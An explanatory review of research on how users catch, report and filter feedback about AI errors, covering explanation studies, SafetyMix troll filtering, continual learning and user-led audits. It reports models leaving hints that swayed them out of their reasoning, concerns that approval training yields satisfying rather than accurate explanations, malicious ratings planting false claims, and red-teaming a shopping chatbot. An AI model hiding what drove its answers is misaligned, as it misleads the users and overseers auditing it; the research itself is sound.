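Arguments against an answer may also help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. Their reported results imply that people caught about 47% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 42% when they saw an argument for the answer, 45% when they saw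 the model's full reasoning, and 53% when they saw arguments on both sides.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But each group had 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers, which is too little data to rule out chance as the cause of the differences. Still, the idea is easy to try, since a user can ask any chatbot for the best case against its own answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes scoring explanations on whether they help people separate right answers from wrong ones, and reports that improving this score requires outside information suited to the subject.

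Developers cannot learn which explanations help just by asking users. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people recruited in university classes six formats of AI reasoning, some containing a planted error. The most popular format set out a plan and then carried it out. People reading it thought they saw errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions and located 57.1% of the planted errors. People reading plain step-by-step text thought they saw errors in 7.7% of the correct solutions and located 95.5% of the planted errors. If people reported every error they thought they saw, the popular format would produce about two and a half times as many mistaken reports on correct solutions as plain text. The comparison is imperfect because, for one of the three types of problem, the researchers planted errors in only two formats.

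People's trust is also a poor guide to whether a model's reasoning is sound. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants trusted a model's reasoning mainly when they agreed with its conclusion, even if the reasoning was flawed, and higher trust was associated with finding fewer errors.

### Why a chatbot's reasons may not be the real ones

Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try again with follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain why the answer might be wrong. People kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three they changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and in two of those ChatGPT had also switched to the right answer. People's confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The group was small, but the study found no evidence that questioning the chatbot was an effective way to find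 its mistakes.

One problem is that "explanation" can mean either reasons why an answer is correct or an account of what caused the system to give it. A language model generates text a little at a time, choosing each piece to fit the text so far. When someone asks why it gave an answer, that answer is already part of the text, so the model produces reasons that fit it. This process doesn't guarantee that the reasons match the computation that produced the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that training on users' approval might make the problem worse, by leading a model to give the explanation users will find satisfying instead of the accurate one. However, it also reports that targeted training can teach models to disclose some things accurately, including hidden objectives.

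A model's apology is weak evidence that it has corrected a mistake. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models guessed authors' ages and explained their guesses. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and 68 of its 114 used some form of the word "stereotype". It was also the least accurate of the six in one version of the test, and the most confident. A user who read its explanations might think the model had understood its mistake, but a new conversation would start without any memory of the old one.

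To measure how often models leave a real influence on their answers out of their written reasoning, researchers can add one on purpose. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Young then repeated each question with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted option, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

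There were 10,276 such switches, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across models, it was 79.4% when the hint was a leaked answer key, but 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of classifying the same cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier test by other researchers found 39%. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. The safest conclusion is that omissions are common and their frequency varies widely between models.

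Users often see even less than this, because many products show the final answer and at most a summary of the reasoning. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched models' reasoning and final answers for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had followed it. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and in neither place in another 11.8%, so about two-thirds of the final answers gave no sign of what had led the model to the wrong option. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers. A keyword search misses paraphrases, so the true share of omissions may be somewhat lower.

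*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this kind of test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account may reasonably leave out one influence and still describe others correctly. But if the missing influence caused an error, the omission is serious for someone trying to find that error.

Reading a model's reasoning steps closely may not help either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question on different occasions. The reasoning steps were usually very similar, and only the final attribution differed. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed along with its answer.

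Explanations can still help predict how a model behaves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age and one other detail. Other AI models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, both without and with its explanation for the first case. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% achieves 9 of the 30 available points, or 30%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones, so models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

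The predictors in this study were machines, but Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that explanations also helped people predict a model's answers to related questions. This could help users audit a system for a pattern of bad behaviour, where the aim is to anticipate what it will do next.

Mayne and colleagues also found that 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. A user who only asked for the reason in the first case would have had nothing to report, because the principle sounds reasonable, but trying both versions would have given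 them clear evidence of inconsistent treatment. When users suspect bias, changing one detail and asking again is therefore often a better test than asking the model why.

### From a caught error to a usable report

One of Kim and colleagues' questions was whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The answer is no, since Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or 48%. Suppose a chatbot answers yes and fluently explains that Brazil is by far the largest country on the continent, has several of the biggest cities, and has a far larger population than any neighbour. These facts are true, but they don't give the reader a way to test the two-thirds claim. A suspicious user can press thumbs down or write "this seems wrong", but the developer then has to research the question, and has no reason to pick this complaint out from thousands of mistaken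 ones.

Suppose the chatbot gives the same wrong answer with a link to a table of South American populations. A user who opens it can write: "The answer says more than two-thirds. The linked table gives Brazil 213 million out of 440 million, which is 48%." The developer can confirm this in a minute, and a filter can give more weight to reports that include evidence. The report also helps locate the fault, because the chatbot linked to a suitable source and still gave the wrong answer, so the problem is probably in how it reads or calculates, not in its search.

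Most users would not open the link, so showing the relevant rows of the table beside the answer would be better. A written justification can serve the same purpose if it includes facts that users can check. In the actual experiment, Theta's explanation for "yes" gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, and several participants pointed out that these figures contradicted the answer. But the figures came from the same model that got the answer wrong, so a careful report would still need a source for them.

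Kim, Irons, Palod, Cohen and their colleagues measured whether people accepted or corrected one answer at a time. Where the researchers gave a session length, it was about 15 to 20 minutes. None of them measured whether a participant would have reported the error, or whether a report would have led to a fix. Kim's participants could write a follow-up question but received no reply.

The test conditions also differ from ordinary use in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Between 30% and 50% of the answers in these four sets of experiments were wrong, far more than most users of a current chatbot would expect on simple factual questions. The participants knew they had to judge or answer each item correctly, so they may have been more alert than someone who wants to finish an email. But they had little personal stake in questions about Brazil or conservation, and a patient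 reading about their own medicine might check much more carefully.

People who notice an error do not always report it, even when they have a professional interest in accuracy. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of false references in scientific papers, surveyed researchers about what they do when they find a suspicious reference, and 44.4% of respondents said they would check it privately or ignore it.

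## Experiments on filtering careless and hostile feedback

Any channel open to every user collects bad feedback. Researchers have tested filters on collections where they knew which contributions were bad, often because they had planted them. The better filters undid much of the damage, mainly by evaluating each person's submissions together instead of one at a time. None worked against every kind of abuse, and most also removed honest people's contributions.

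### Mistakes, carelessness, jokes and campaigns

Many unreliable ratings come from people who mean well but have no settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two collections of the kind of human ratings that developers use to train chatbots for cases where one person had rated the same or a very similar exchange more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave two near-identical requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems harmfulness scores of 100 and 0. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the similar pairs in one collection and 36% in the other. Ghafouri and colleagues say that such contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks.

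Some raters don't do the task. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, used two datasets in which earlier quality checks had marked 15% and 19% of the paid raters as spammers. Most of the spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The few spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas many filters look for people who click at random.

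Members of the public also joke, test limits and insult the chatbot. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, asked crowdworkers to rate messages people had sent to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. The crowdworkers rated 31% of the messages as poor, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. Most of the other poor messages were off topic or made no sense, so a filter for abuse alone would have missed more than half of the poor messages.

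Organised groups are harder to spot because each member can behave almost normally. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), a study of websites that rank chatbots by public vote, warns that strategic voting is hard to detect if a group shares the work or if each person manipulates only some of their votes.

### The SafetyMix experiment

Ju and colleagues built SafetyMix, a test in which simulated users teach a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. The messages came from a pool of 30,000 that crowdworkers had written and labelled for earlier research, about 10% of them unsafe. Half of the messages in the pool were deliberately difficult, such as hostile remarks without swear words. For each run, the researchers divided 200 messages among simulated users, about ten each. Half of the users were honest and always labelled correctly, and the other half were one of six kinds of troll.

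| Kind of troll | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Reversed 80% of the time |
| Master | Difficult, safe and unsafe | Reversed 80% of the time |
| Lazy | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Random 80% of the time |
| Safe | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight | Difficult and unsafe only | Always "safe" |

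After training, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. They averaged its error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so a model that called everything safe would have an error rate of 50% rather than 10%.

Most of the filters began with the same cross-check:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several parts and set one part aside.
2. Train a model on the other parts and have it predict the labels in the part set aside.
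3. Repeat until every message has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.

The filters then used the predictions in different ways:

- Removing single examples deletes every label that disagrees with its prediction.
- Removing users works out how often each person's labels disagree with the predictions, and deletes everything from anyone above a cut-off.
- Doing both deletes the users above the cut-off, and then deletes the remaining labels that disagree.
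- The soft score mixes trust in one label with trust in the same person's other labels, and deletes labels that score below a threshold.

Trust in a label is the probability that the cross-checking model assigns to it. If the model gives a message a 60% chance of being unsafe, the label "unsafe" has a trust of 0.6 and the label "safe" has 0.4. The formula is:

score = a × (trust in this label) + (1 − a) × (average trust in the author's other labels)

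Suppose the weight a, which lies between 0 and 1, is 0.5, so both parts count equally, and two people each submit a label with a trust of 0.6. The first person's other labels average 0.2, so the label's score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The second person's other labels average 0.9, so the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter deletes the first label and keeps the second, although the two are equally plausible on their own.

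| Error rate of the trained model | Honest users only | Standard trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Removing single examples | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Removing users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Doing both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, combining user and example removal cut the error rate from 31% to 12%. Even perfect removal would leave an 8% error rate, because the model then has less data to learn from. Removing users alone reduced errors much less, probably because a standard troll labels a fifth of messages correctly and removing the user deletes those labels too.

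The combined filter caught 83% of the standard trolls' bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it deleted were bad. If "bad" here means wrongly labelled, then 80 of 200 labels start out wrong, and the filter deletes about 66 of them along with 57 correct ones. That leaves 77 labels, of which 14 are wrong, so the share of wrong labels falls from 40% to 18%. The filter works here because the model can do without many of the correct labels, but it would be a poor choice for reports of rare failures, where each true report matters.

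None of the six filtering methods beat plain training against gaslight trolls. Plain training had an error rate of 21%. One method, which blends each user's label with the model's own prediction during training, matched that rate, and the other five had error rates of 28–38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that nobody in the data labels such difficult messages correctly, so a cross-check has no correct labels to compare with the trolls' labels. This cannot fully explain the failure, because the filter that removed users deleted 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples and no honest ones, yet still had the highest error rate. The researchers do not explain that result. An organised group pushing one false claim on an obscure subject would probably resemble gaslight trolls more than the other five kinds.

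SafetyMix is artificial in other ways. Few products have as many malicious users as honest ones, real honest users make mistakes, and the simulated trolls never change tactics. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who watch a system learn and adjust what they submit, and calculated an upper limit on the damage such attackers can do. In the simplest case, a system estimates an average by moving a little towards each new score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, honest users average 0.3, and 5% of scores come from attackers who always submit 1. The estimate then settles around 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.335. Pulling the estimate towards zero reduces the attackers' effect, but makes the estimate less accurate when everyone is honest. Bose and colleagues worked out these limits only for averages and simple linear classifiers.

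Ju and colleagues also tested their method on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and the majority decided. An existing safety classifier scored the messages. The soft score, which also takes the same person's other messages into account, identified poor messages better than scoring each message alone, and this held for several choices of the weight. Because these people had not rated any responses, the test showed that bad behaviour tends to come from the same people, but not that their ratings would be wrong.

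### Reading users' replies as feedback

Filtering is harder when the feedback is implicit, because the developer first has to recognise it. Liu and colleagues sorted negative feedback into four types: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for clarification or missing information. The last type overlaps with explanation requests, so a developer who trains on these signals may treat a user's question as negative feedback on the answer. Automatic sorting was also unreliable. GPT-4o-mini was right 49% of the time when labelling each later message in a conversation as one of the four types, as praise or as no feedback.

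Praise needs filtering too, since people sometimes praise a model for complying with improper requests. In both conversation collections that Liu and colleagues studied, messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample, and in one collection some of the praise was meant to encourage the model to continue with harmful tasks. A filter that accepts all positive feedback would let the model learn from such praise.

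Training on implicit feedback gave mixed results. The researchers first rewarded two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, for answers that had drawn praise and penalised them for answers that had drawn complaints. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, hardly changed from 6.09. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the source of the conversations, while Mistral mostly improved.

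Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers, using either the original request alone or the request and the user's complaint, and trained the models on the results. For conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chatbot use, adding the complaint raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 27.97 to 23.38. They suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model that learns to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely.

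An AI judge produced both sets of scores, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such judges undervalue what users contribute. They had a model compare corrected answers with uncorrected ones. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the fault without feedback, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. Filters like those in SafetyMix, which delete whatever a model disagrees with, are therefore likely to make the most mistakes on questions where users know something the model doesn't, which is where their feedback is worth most.

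### Filters for a model that keeps learning

Ju and colleagues trained each model once, and left open whether errors would build up if it kept learning from its users. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this with simulated users and a very small model that shopped in a simulated online store. Each day the model attempted 30 purchases, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge knew which attempts had really succeeded, the model's test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

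In the more realistic versions, the judge was a second small model that read only the user's request and reaction. One such filter scored politeness as approval. When the shopping model bought nothing for a customer who wanted loafers, the customer wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The filter gave this the top score, which put the failed attempt into the training data. In three of five runs, one to three such thank-yous got into the first night's training. The shopping model's score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

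Kongsilp then built a stricter filter that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. But it recognised only 59% of users' plain acceptances, down from 70%. Four of the five runs with the stricter filter scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the ideal judge's 63, then declined to 9–22 by day 60. These runs learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the ideal judge. Kongsilp doesn't know whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline, since other runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

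Even a filter that interprets feedback correctly can't make up for what users don't know. In a second set of tests, the models worked in customer service, and customers couldn't see whether their booking or order had been changed. Customers sincerely thanked the models for failures, and 80% of the conversations that the stricter filter accepted were failures of this kind. After training, the larger of the two models completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Filter errors were not the only cause of the drop, because the same model fell to 13% even when it trained only on true successes.

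These models are far smaller than commercial chatbots, and in the store they mostly learned simply to complete a purchase. Kongsilp also designed the stricter filter after seeing the earlier one fail, and the stricter filter's instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers message. The customer service tests are a fairer test because Kongsilp did not design those customers.

### Honest people whom filters remove

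When every SafetyMix user was honest, most filters raised the error rate from 4% to 5% or 6% because they deleted some correct labels. Filtering does more harm on questions where reasonable people disagree. Fleisig and colleagues tested three common ways of scoring raters, removing the lowest-scoring people first. They used judgements of harmful language and a survey of crowdworkers. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average answer away from that of the actual non-spammers, and the filters often removed people who merely disagreed. On the survey, no filter sorted spammers from honest people more accurately than treating everyone as honest.

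A minority's views can be lost even if no raters are removed. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority, who labelled 500 items. Standard methods of combining labels, including that of Dawid and Skene, recovered the majority's view well. They did worse on the minority's view as the share of disputed items grew, because they treat departures from the consensus as errors. NUTMEG estimates a separate answer for each group and recovered both views, though the minority's less accurately. Its estimates of individual raters' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true figures, against 0.58 for the closest standard method. But it assumes that members of a group agree, and it needs to know each person's group, while the developer of a public chatbot often knows little about its users' backgrounds.

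Filtering can also shift what counts as harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Consistent raters had given harm scores about 13 points higher, so the filtered group was stricter. Age, politics, personality and similar traits hardly predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so a developer could not have screened them out in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would be better, so it isn't clear that the stricter verdicts were right.

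### Common-sense filters and the evidence for them

A developer can also use simpler rules. Researchers have tested some of these, or similar ones, but others rest mostly on common sense.

- Limit how much one account can count. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends this for Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, because an attacker then has to create more accounts. The limit must be high enough for honest heavy users. *Leaderboard Hacking* adds that voters might have to log in and verify who they are, which would probably put off some people with sensitive complaints. Neither measure stops a large group of real people.

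- Merge duplicates, but keep a count of how many different people reported the problem. This is untested as a defence against abuse. The nearest evidence comes from Kongsilp, whose first runs counted every step of an attempt as a separate lesson, so that a long failure outweighed a short success. When each attempt counted once and the model waited for five lessons before training, two of five runs collapsed instead of three, which is too small a difference to prove anything.

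- Ask for evidence. In a smaller sample of their faulty answers, Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how much detail the simulated feedback gave. The weaker model repaired 60% of the answers when the feedback said only that something was wrong, 66% when it identified the problem and 81% when it explained the fix, compared with 49% without feedback. Nobody in these experiments tested whether asking for evidence also puts off false reports. Requiring it would certainly lose some true ones, since most users write very little, so it is safer to handle reports with evidence first than to reject the others.

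- Keep track records. SafetyMix provides the best support, because the strongest results against standard trolls came from filters that used each person's other labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to chatbot training by estimating each rater's reliability from conflicting judgements and giving consistent ones more weight. The danger is that a low score may mean dissent and not carelessness. New users have no record at all. A developer should therefore use the score mainly to adjust weights, and remove very few people.

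- Have people review severe reports, whatever the automatic score. The experiments did not test this directly. They do show what is at stake, since perfect removal of gaslight trolls' labels would have cut the error rate from 21% to 5%, while the automatic filters achieved nothing. Human reviewers would not be perfect either. Given how often raters contradict themselves about harm, a severe report deserves at least two reviewers.

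- Allow no direct path from clicks to the model. Kongsilp's shopping model took a test every morning, but it kept each night's training whatever the result. Discarding any update that lowered the score would probably have prevented the three first-night collapses, though Kongsilp did not try it. The test would need to cover more than general ability, because Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a few hundred malicious ratings could plant false claims in small models without noticeably lowering their scores on standard benchmarks.

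## Field studies of ordinary users auditing AI systems

Users sometimes find faults that a developer's own tests and outside experts have missed. Whether those faults get fixed depends largely on who hears about them and how easily that person can check them. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) gave the name "everyday audits" to cases where people run into harmful behaviour while using a system normally and then investigate it, often together. They gathered 15 cases from news reports, social media and their own knowledge, and examined four of them closely.

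### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter, now X, used to crop photos automatically to fit its feed. A model predicted where people were most likely to look in a photo, and Twitter centred the preview on that point. In September 2020 a user posted screenshots to show that Zoom had failed to recognise his Black colleague's face. The image showed the two men side by side, but Twitter's preview showed only the user, who has lighter skin. The preview still showed only him after he swapped the two halves and posted the image again.

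Thousands of people joined the discussion, and many ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the model selected McConnell's red tie over Obama's blue one, so the tester swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs.

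One user objected that single examples cannot show a systematic tendency, and another ran 92 comparisons with a standard set of face photographs. Even if the model had no preference, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 56 to 36 about one time in 20, so a test of this size can reliably detect only a strong preference.

Twitter said that it had tested the model for bias before introducing it. Three of its employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), then used the users' complaints as research questions for a much fuller analysis in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They found systematic differences in whom the model kept in the picture. One cause was the rule of cropping around a single point. If two faces score 0.81 and 0.80, the preview shows only the first, so a model that consistently scores one group slightly higher can exclude the other very often.

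Yee and colleagues recommended dropping this kind of automatic cropping and letting users choose how their photos appear. They also argued that group statistics could not settle every complaint. Some users had objected to previews that cut off women's heads and showed their bodies, and such a preview can demean the woman in it even if it rarely happens. Twitter had already promised to rely less on the cropping model, and in May 2021 its phone apps began to show photos of standard shapes in full.

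Users here did much of the work that a company normally does. They reproduced the fault, tested rival explanations for it and collected the results in public, so Twitter's researchers started with a well-defined question.

### What users notice

Shen and colleagues say Twitter missed the bias because people used the cropping in ways its team had not foreseen. Finding other faults takes knowledge that a test team may lack. One company spent months removing gender and racial bias from a program that describes images, and learned only after release that the program labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users then tried their own examples and found the same error for more countries.

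Not all of these users were laypeople. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, was doing an ordinary Google search when she found an advertisement linking her name to an arrest record, and she then ran a formal study. Like the other users, she came across the fault in daily life, where no tester had thought to look.

### Why some audits lead to a fix

The four cases that Shen and colleagues followed closely ended very differently.

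| Audit | What users found or suspected | How they tested it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, race | Previews favoured lighter-skinned people | Many people posted and compared test images | A company study, then far less cropping |
| Twitter, gender | A preview cut off two women's heads but neither man's | Very little testing | No change when users first raised it in 2019 |
| Yelp | The review site hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising | Owners watched their reviews after sales calls and compared notes | Almost 700 lawsuits by the researchers' count, all unsuccessful |
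| Booking.com | A hotel given the lowest mark on everything still scored 2.5 out of 10 | Guests separately tried different marks | The lowest score became 1, and guests could set the overall score themselves |

Both Twitter audits concerned the same model, and the people who started them had similar numbers of followers. The gender complaint drew only a handful of participants in 2019, and Twitter's researchers looked into it only after the racial complaint had become news. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more willing to join the racial audit in 2020, but they leave the question open.

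Publicity also didn't settle the Yelp dispute. Owners could see reviews disappear after they refused to advertise, but not what would have happened to the same reviews if they had accepted. The Booking.com fault got little attention, but any guest could reproduce it in a minute. The researchers think the later change was probably an indirect result of the complaints, though they have no direct evidence from the company.

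These cases don't show how often everyday audits succeed. The researchers started with prominent examples and then searched the news and social media, so they would have missed most unsuccessful complaints.

### Editors and Wikipedia's edit scores

Halfaker and Geiger (2019) report in *ORES* that Wikipedia's language editions together received about 290,000 edits a day. Volunteers checking ten edits a minute would have needed 483 hours a day to review them all for vandalism. The ORES service scored edits so that volunteers could concentrate on the suspicious ones. A reasonably good model could cut the reviewing workload by 90% and still catch almost all of the most blatant vandalism.

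The scores were often wrong about individual edits. In one test on 19,445 edits to the English Wikipedia, the model labelled 1,125 as damaging, and 713 of those were fine. Editors of the Italian Wikipedia collected such mistakes and noticed that many involved corrections to the verb "to have". The Italian for "has" is "ha", which the developers had included in a list of informal English words because vandals type it as laughter. The developers took it off the list and released an improved model.

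Several features of ORES made this easier. Anyone could look up any edit's score, so a developer could check each reported mistake directly. The service also published its models' error rates. The team, made up of paid Wikimedia Foundation staff and volunteers, already built its models in consultation with editors, who could request new ones. But nobody could put a new model into service without the team's approval, so the editors' reports went to people who weighed them before changing anything. The editors also used the scores in their own work, so they benefited directly when the scores improved.

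### Studies that recruit users as auditors

Researchers have also tried to organise user audits. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, chose 23 people with varied backgrounds from 65 who had filled in a questionnaire. Each spent about an hour looking for harmful results in Google Images while explaining their thinking aloud. For the next 14 days they kept a diary of harmful behaviour in any system they used, and some then met in groups to discuss what they had found.

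The diaries produced 160 reports with evidence, covering topics such as gender, disability, religion and body type. The researchers paid each participant $5 per report for up to six reports, but participants submitted about seven on average, so some continued without pay. Participants' own experiences of bias strongly influenced where they looked, and discussion helped them interpret what they found. They did not represent all users, since no applicants described themselves as very conservative and there were twice as many women as men in the group.

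A few examples from one person may look like bad luck, and labelling thousands of outputs takes too long. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel to get round this. It lets users audit Perspective API, a program that publishers use to score how toxic a comment is. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments close to the line between toxic and nontoxic.
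2. In about 30 seconds, IndieLabel trains a small model to predict how this user would rate a much larger set of comments.
3. The user picks a topic, or creates one from a list of words, and sees a chart of where Perspective's scores differ from the user's predicted ratings.
4. The user reads the comments behind the differences, selects examples and writes down why Perspective is wrong about them.

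The prediction in the second step uses collaborative filtering, a technique that websites also use to recommend films. Perspective learned from comments that many people had rated, and its training data include each person's ratings. Suppose the new user's 20 ratings closely match those of one past rater, Ana, but are much less similar to those of another, Ben. The tool might give Ana's ratings a weight of 80% and Ben's 20%. If Ana gave another comment a 4 and Ben gave it a 1, the predicted rating is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. If Perspective scored that comment as harmless, the chart would show it as a likely error.

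The chart therefore shows disagreement with an estimate of the user's opinion. The estimate is probably least accurate for people whose views few past raters shared, and these people may have the most to report. Users can catch such mistakes when they read the comments in the last step.

Lam and colleagues tried the tool with 17 people without technical training. An audit of several topics took about half an hour. The participants found problems that expert audits had already identified, and some that had received less attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled forms of hate that reinforce stigma, and it penalised slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Participants also disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted it banned altogether. No single rule would satisfy both groups, but the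 audit would at least make a developer aware that it was choosing between them.

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit, later put IndieLabel online. Lam, Pan and colleagues explain in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that users can send their reports to the alliance's public database of AI vulnerabilities. The database keeps a record of the reports, but the people who run it can't change Perspective. Lam told Stanford HAI that an audit without the developer's cooperation has to rely on public pressure.

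Companies have been slow to adopt such methods. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes a wide gap between the research and what companies do. According to Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, practitioners who want users' help often turn to crowdworkers, and the results may not be the most useful.

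WeAudit (2025) is a system for auditing image generators, designed with both users and AI practitioners. Users explore prompts and inspect the resulting pictures, then reflect on, report, discuss and verify their findings. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the system's field study, which lasted several weeks. Users found subtle failures that others had overlooked. Practitioners considered the reports good enough to act on and were interested in using them in regular evaluations, which is encouraging but does not show that the failures were fixed.

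### Dividing the work between people and AI

Park and colleagues then tested whether AI programs could make auditors more productive. In February 2026, 71 students in one university course tried to provoke failures in a shopping chatbot, such as dangerous recommendations or invented product specifications. Each spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with three AI helpers. One suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures in the chatbot's replies, and the third drafted the report. About half of the students worked alone first.

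| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to make the chatbot fail | 248 | 310 |
| Successful attempts, by the students' own verdict | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average number of strategies each student tried | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts that students rated high or critical in severity | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Students described the suggested messages as most useful when they had no attack in mind. However, six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, and one began writing messages in the style of the suggestions. As a group, the students had already tried every type of attack without help, so the AI helped individuals try more types but added none that were new to the group.

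The students also deferred to the program that flagged failures. It flagged 275 of the 310 attempts, although the students counted only 51 as successful. If their verdicts were right, at least 224 of the flags were false alarms. Yet the students recorded the same type of failure as the program in 264 of the 275 cases, and the same severity in 222. At least 82 unsuccessful attempts in the assisted sessions had a high or critical rating, so a developer who sorted the records by severity would find many harmless replies near the top.

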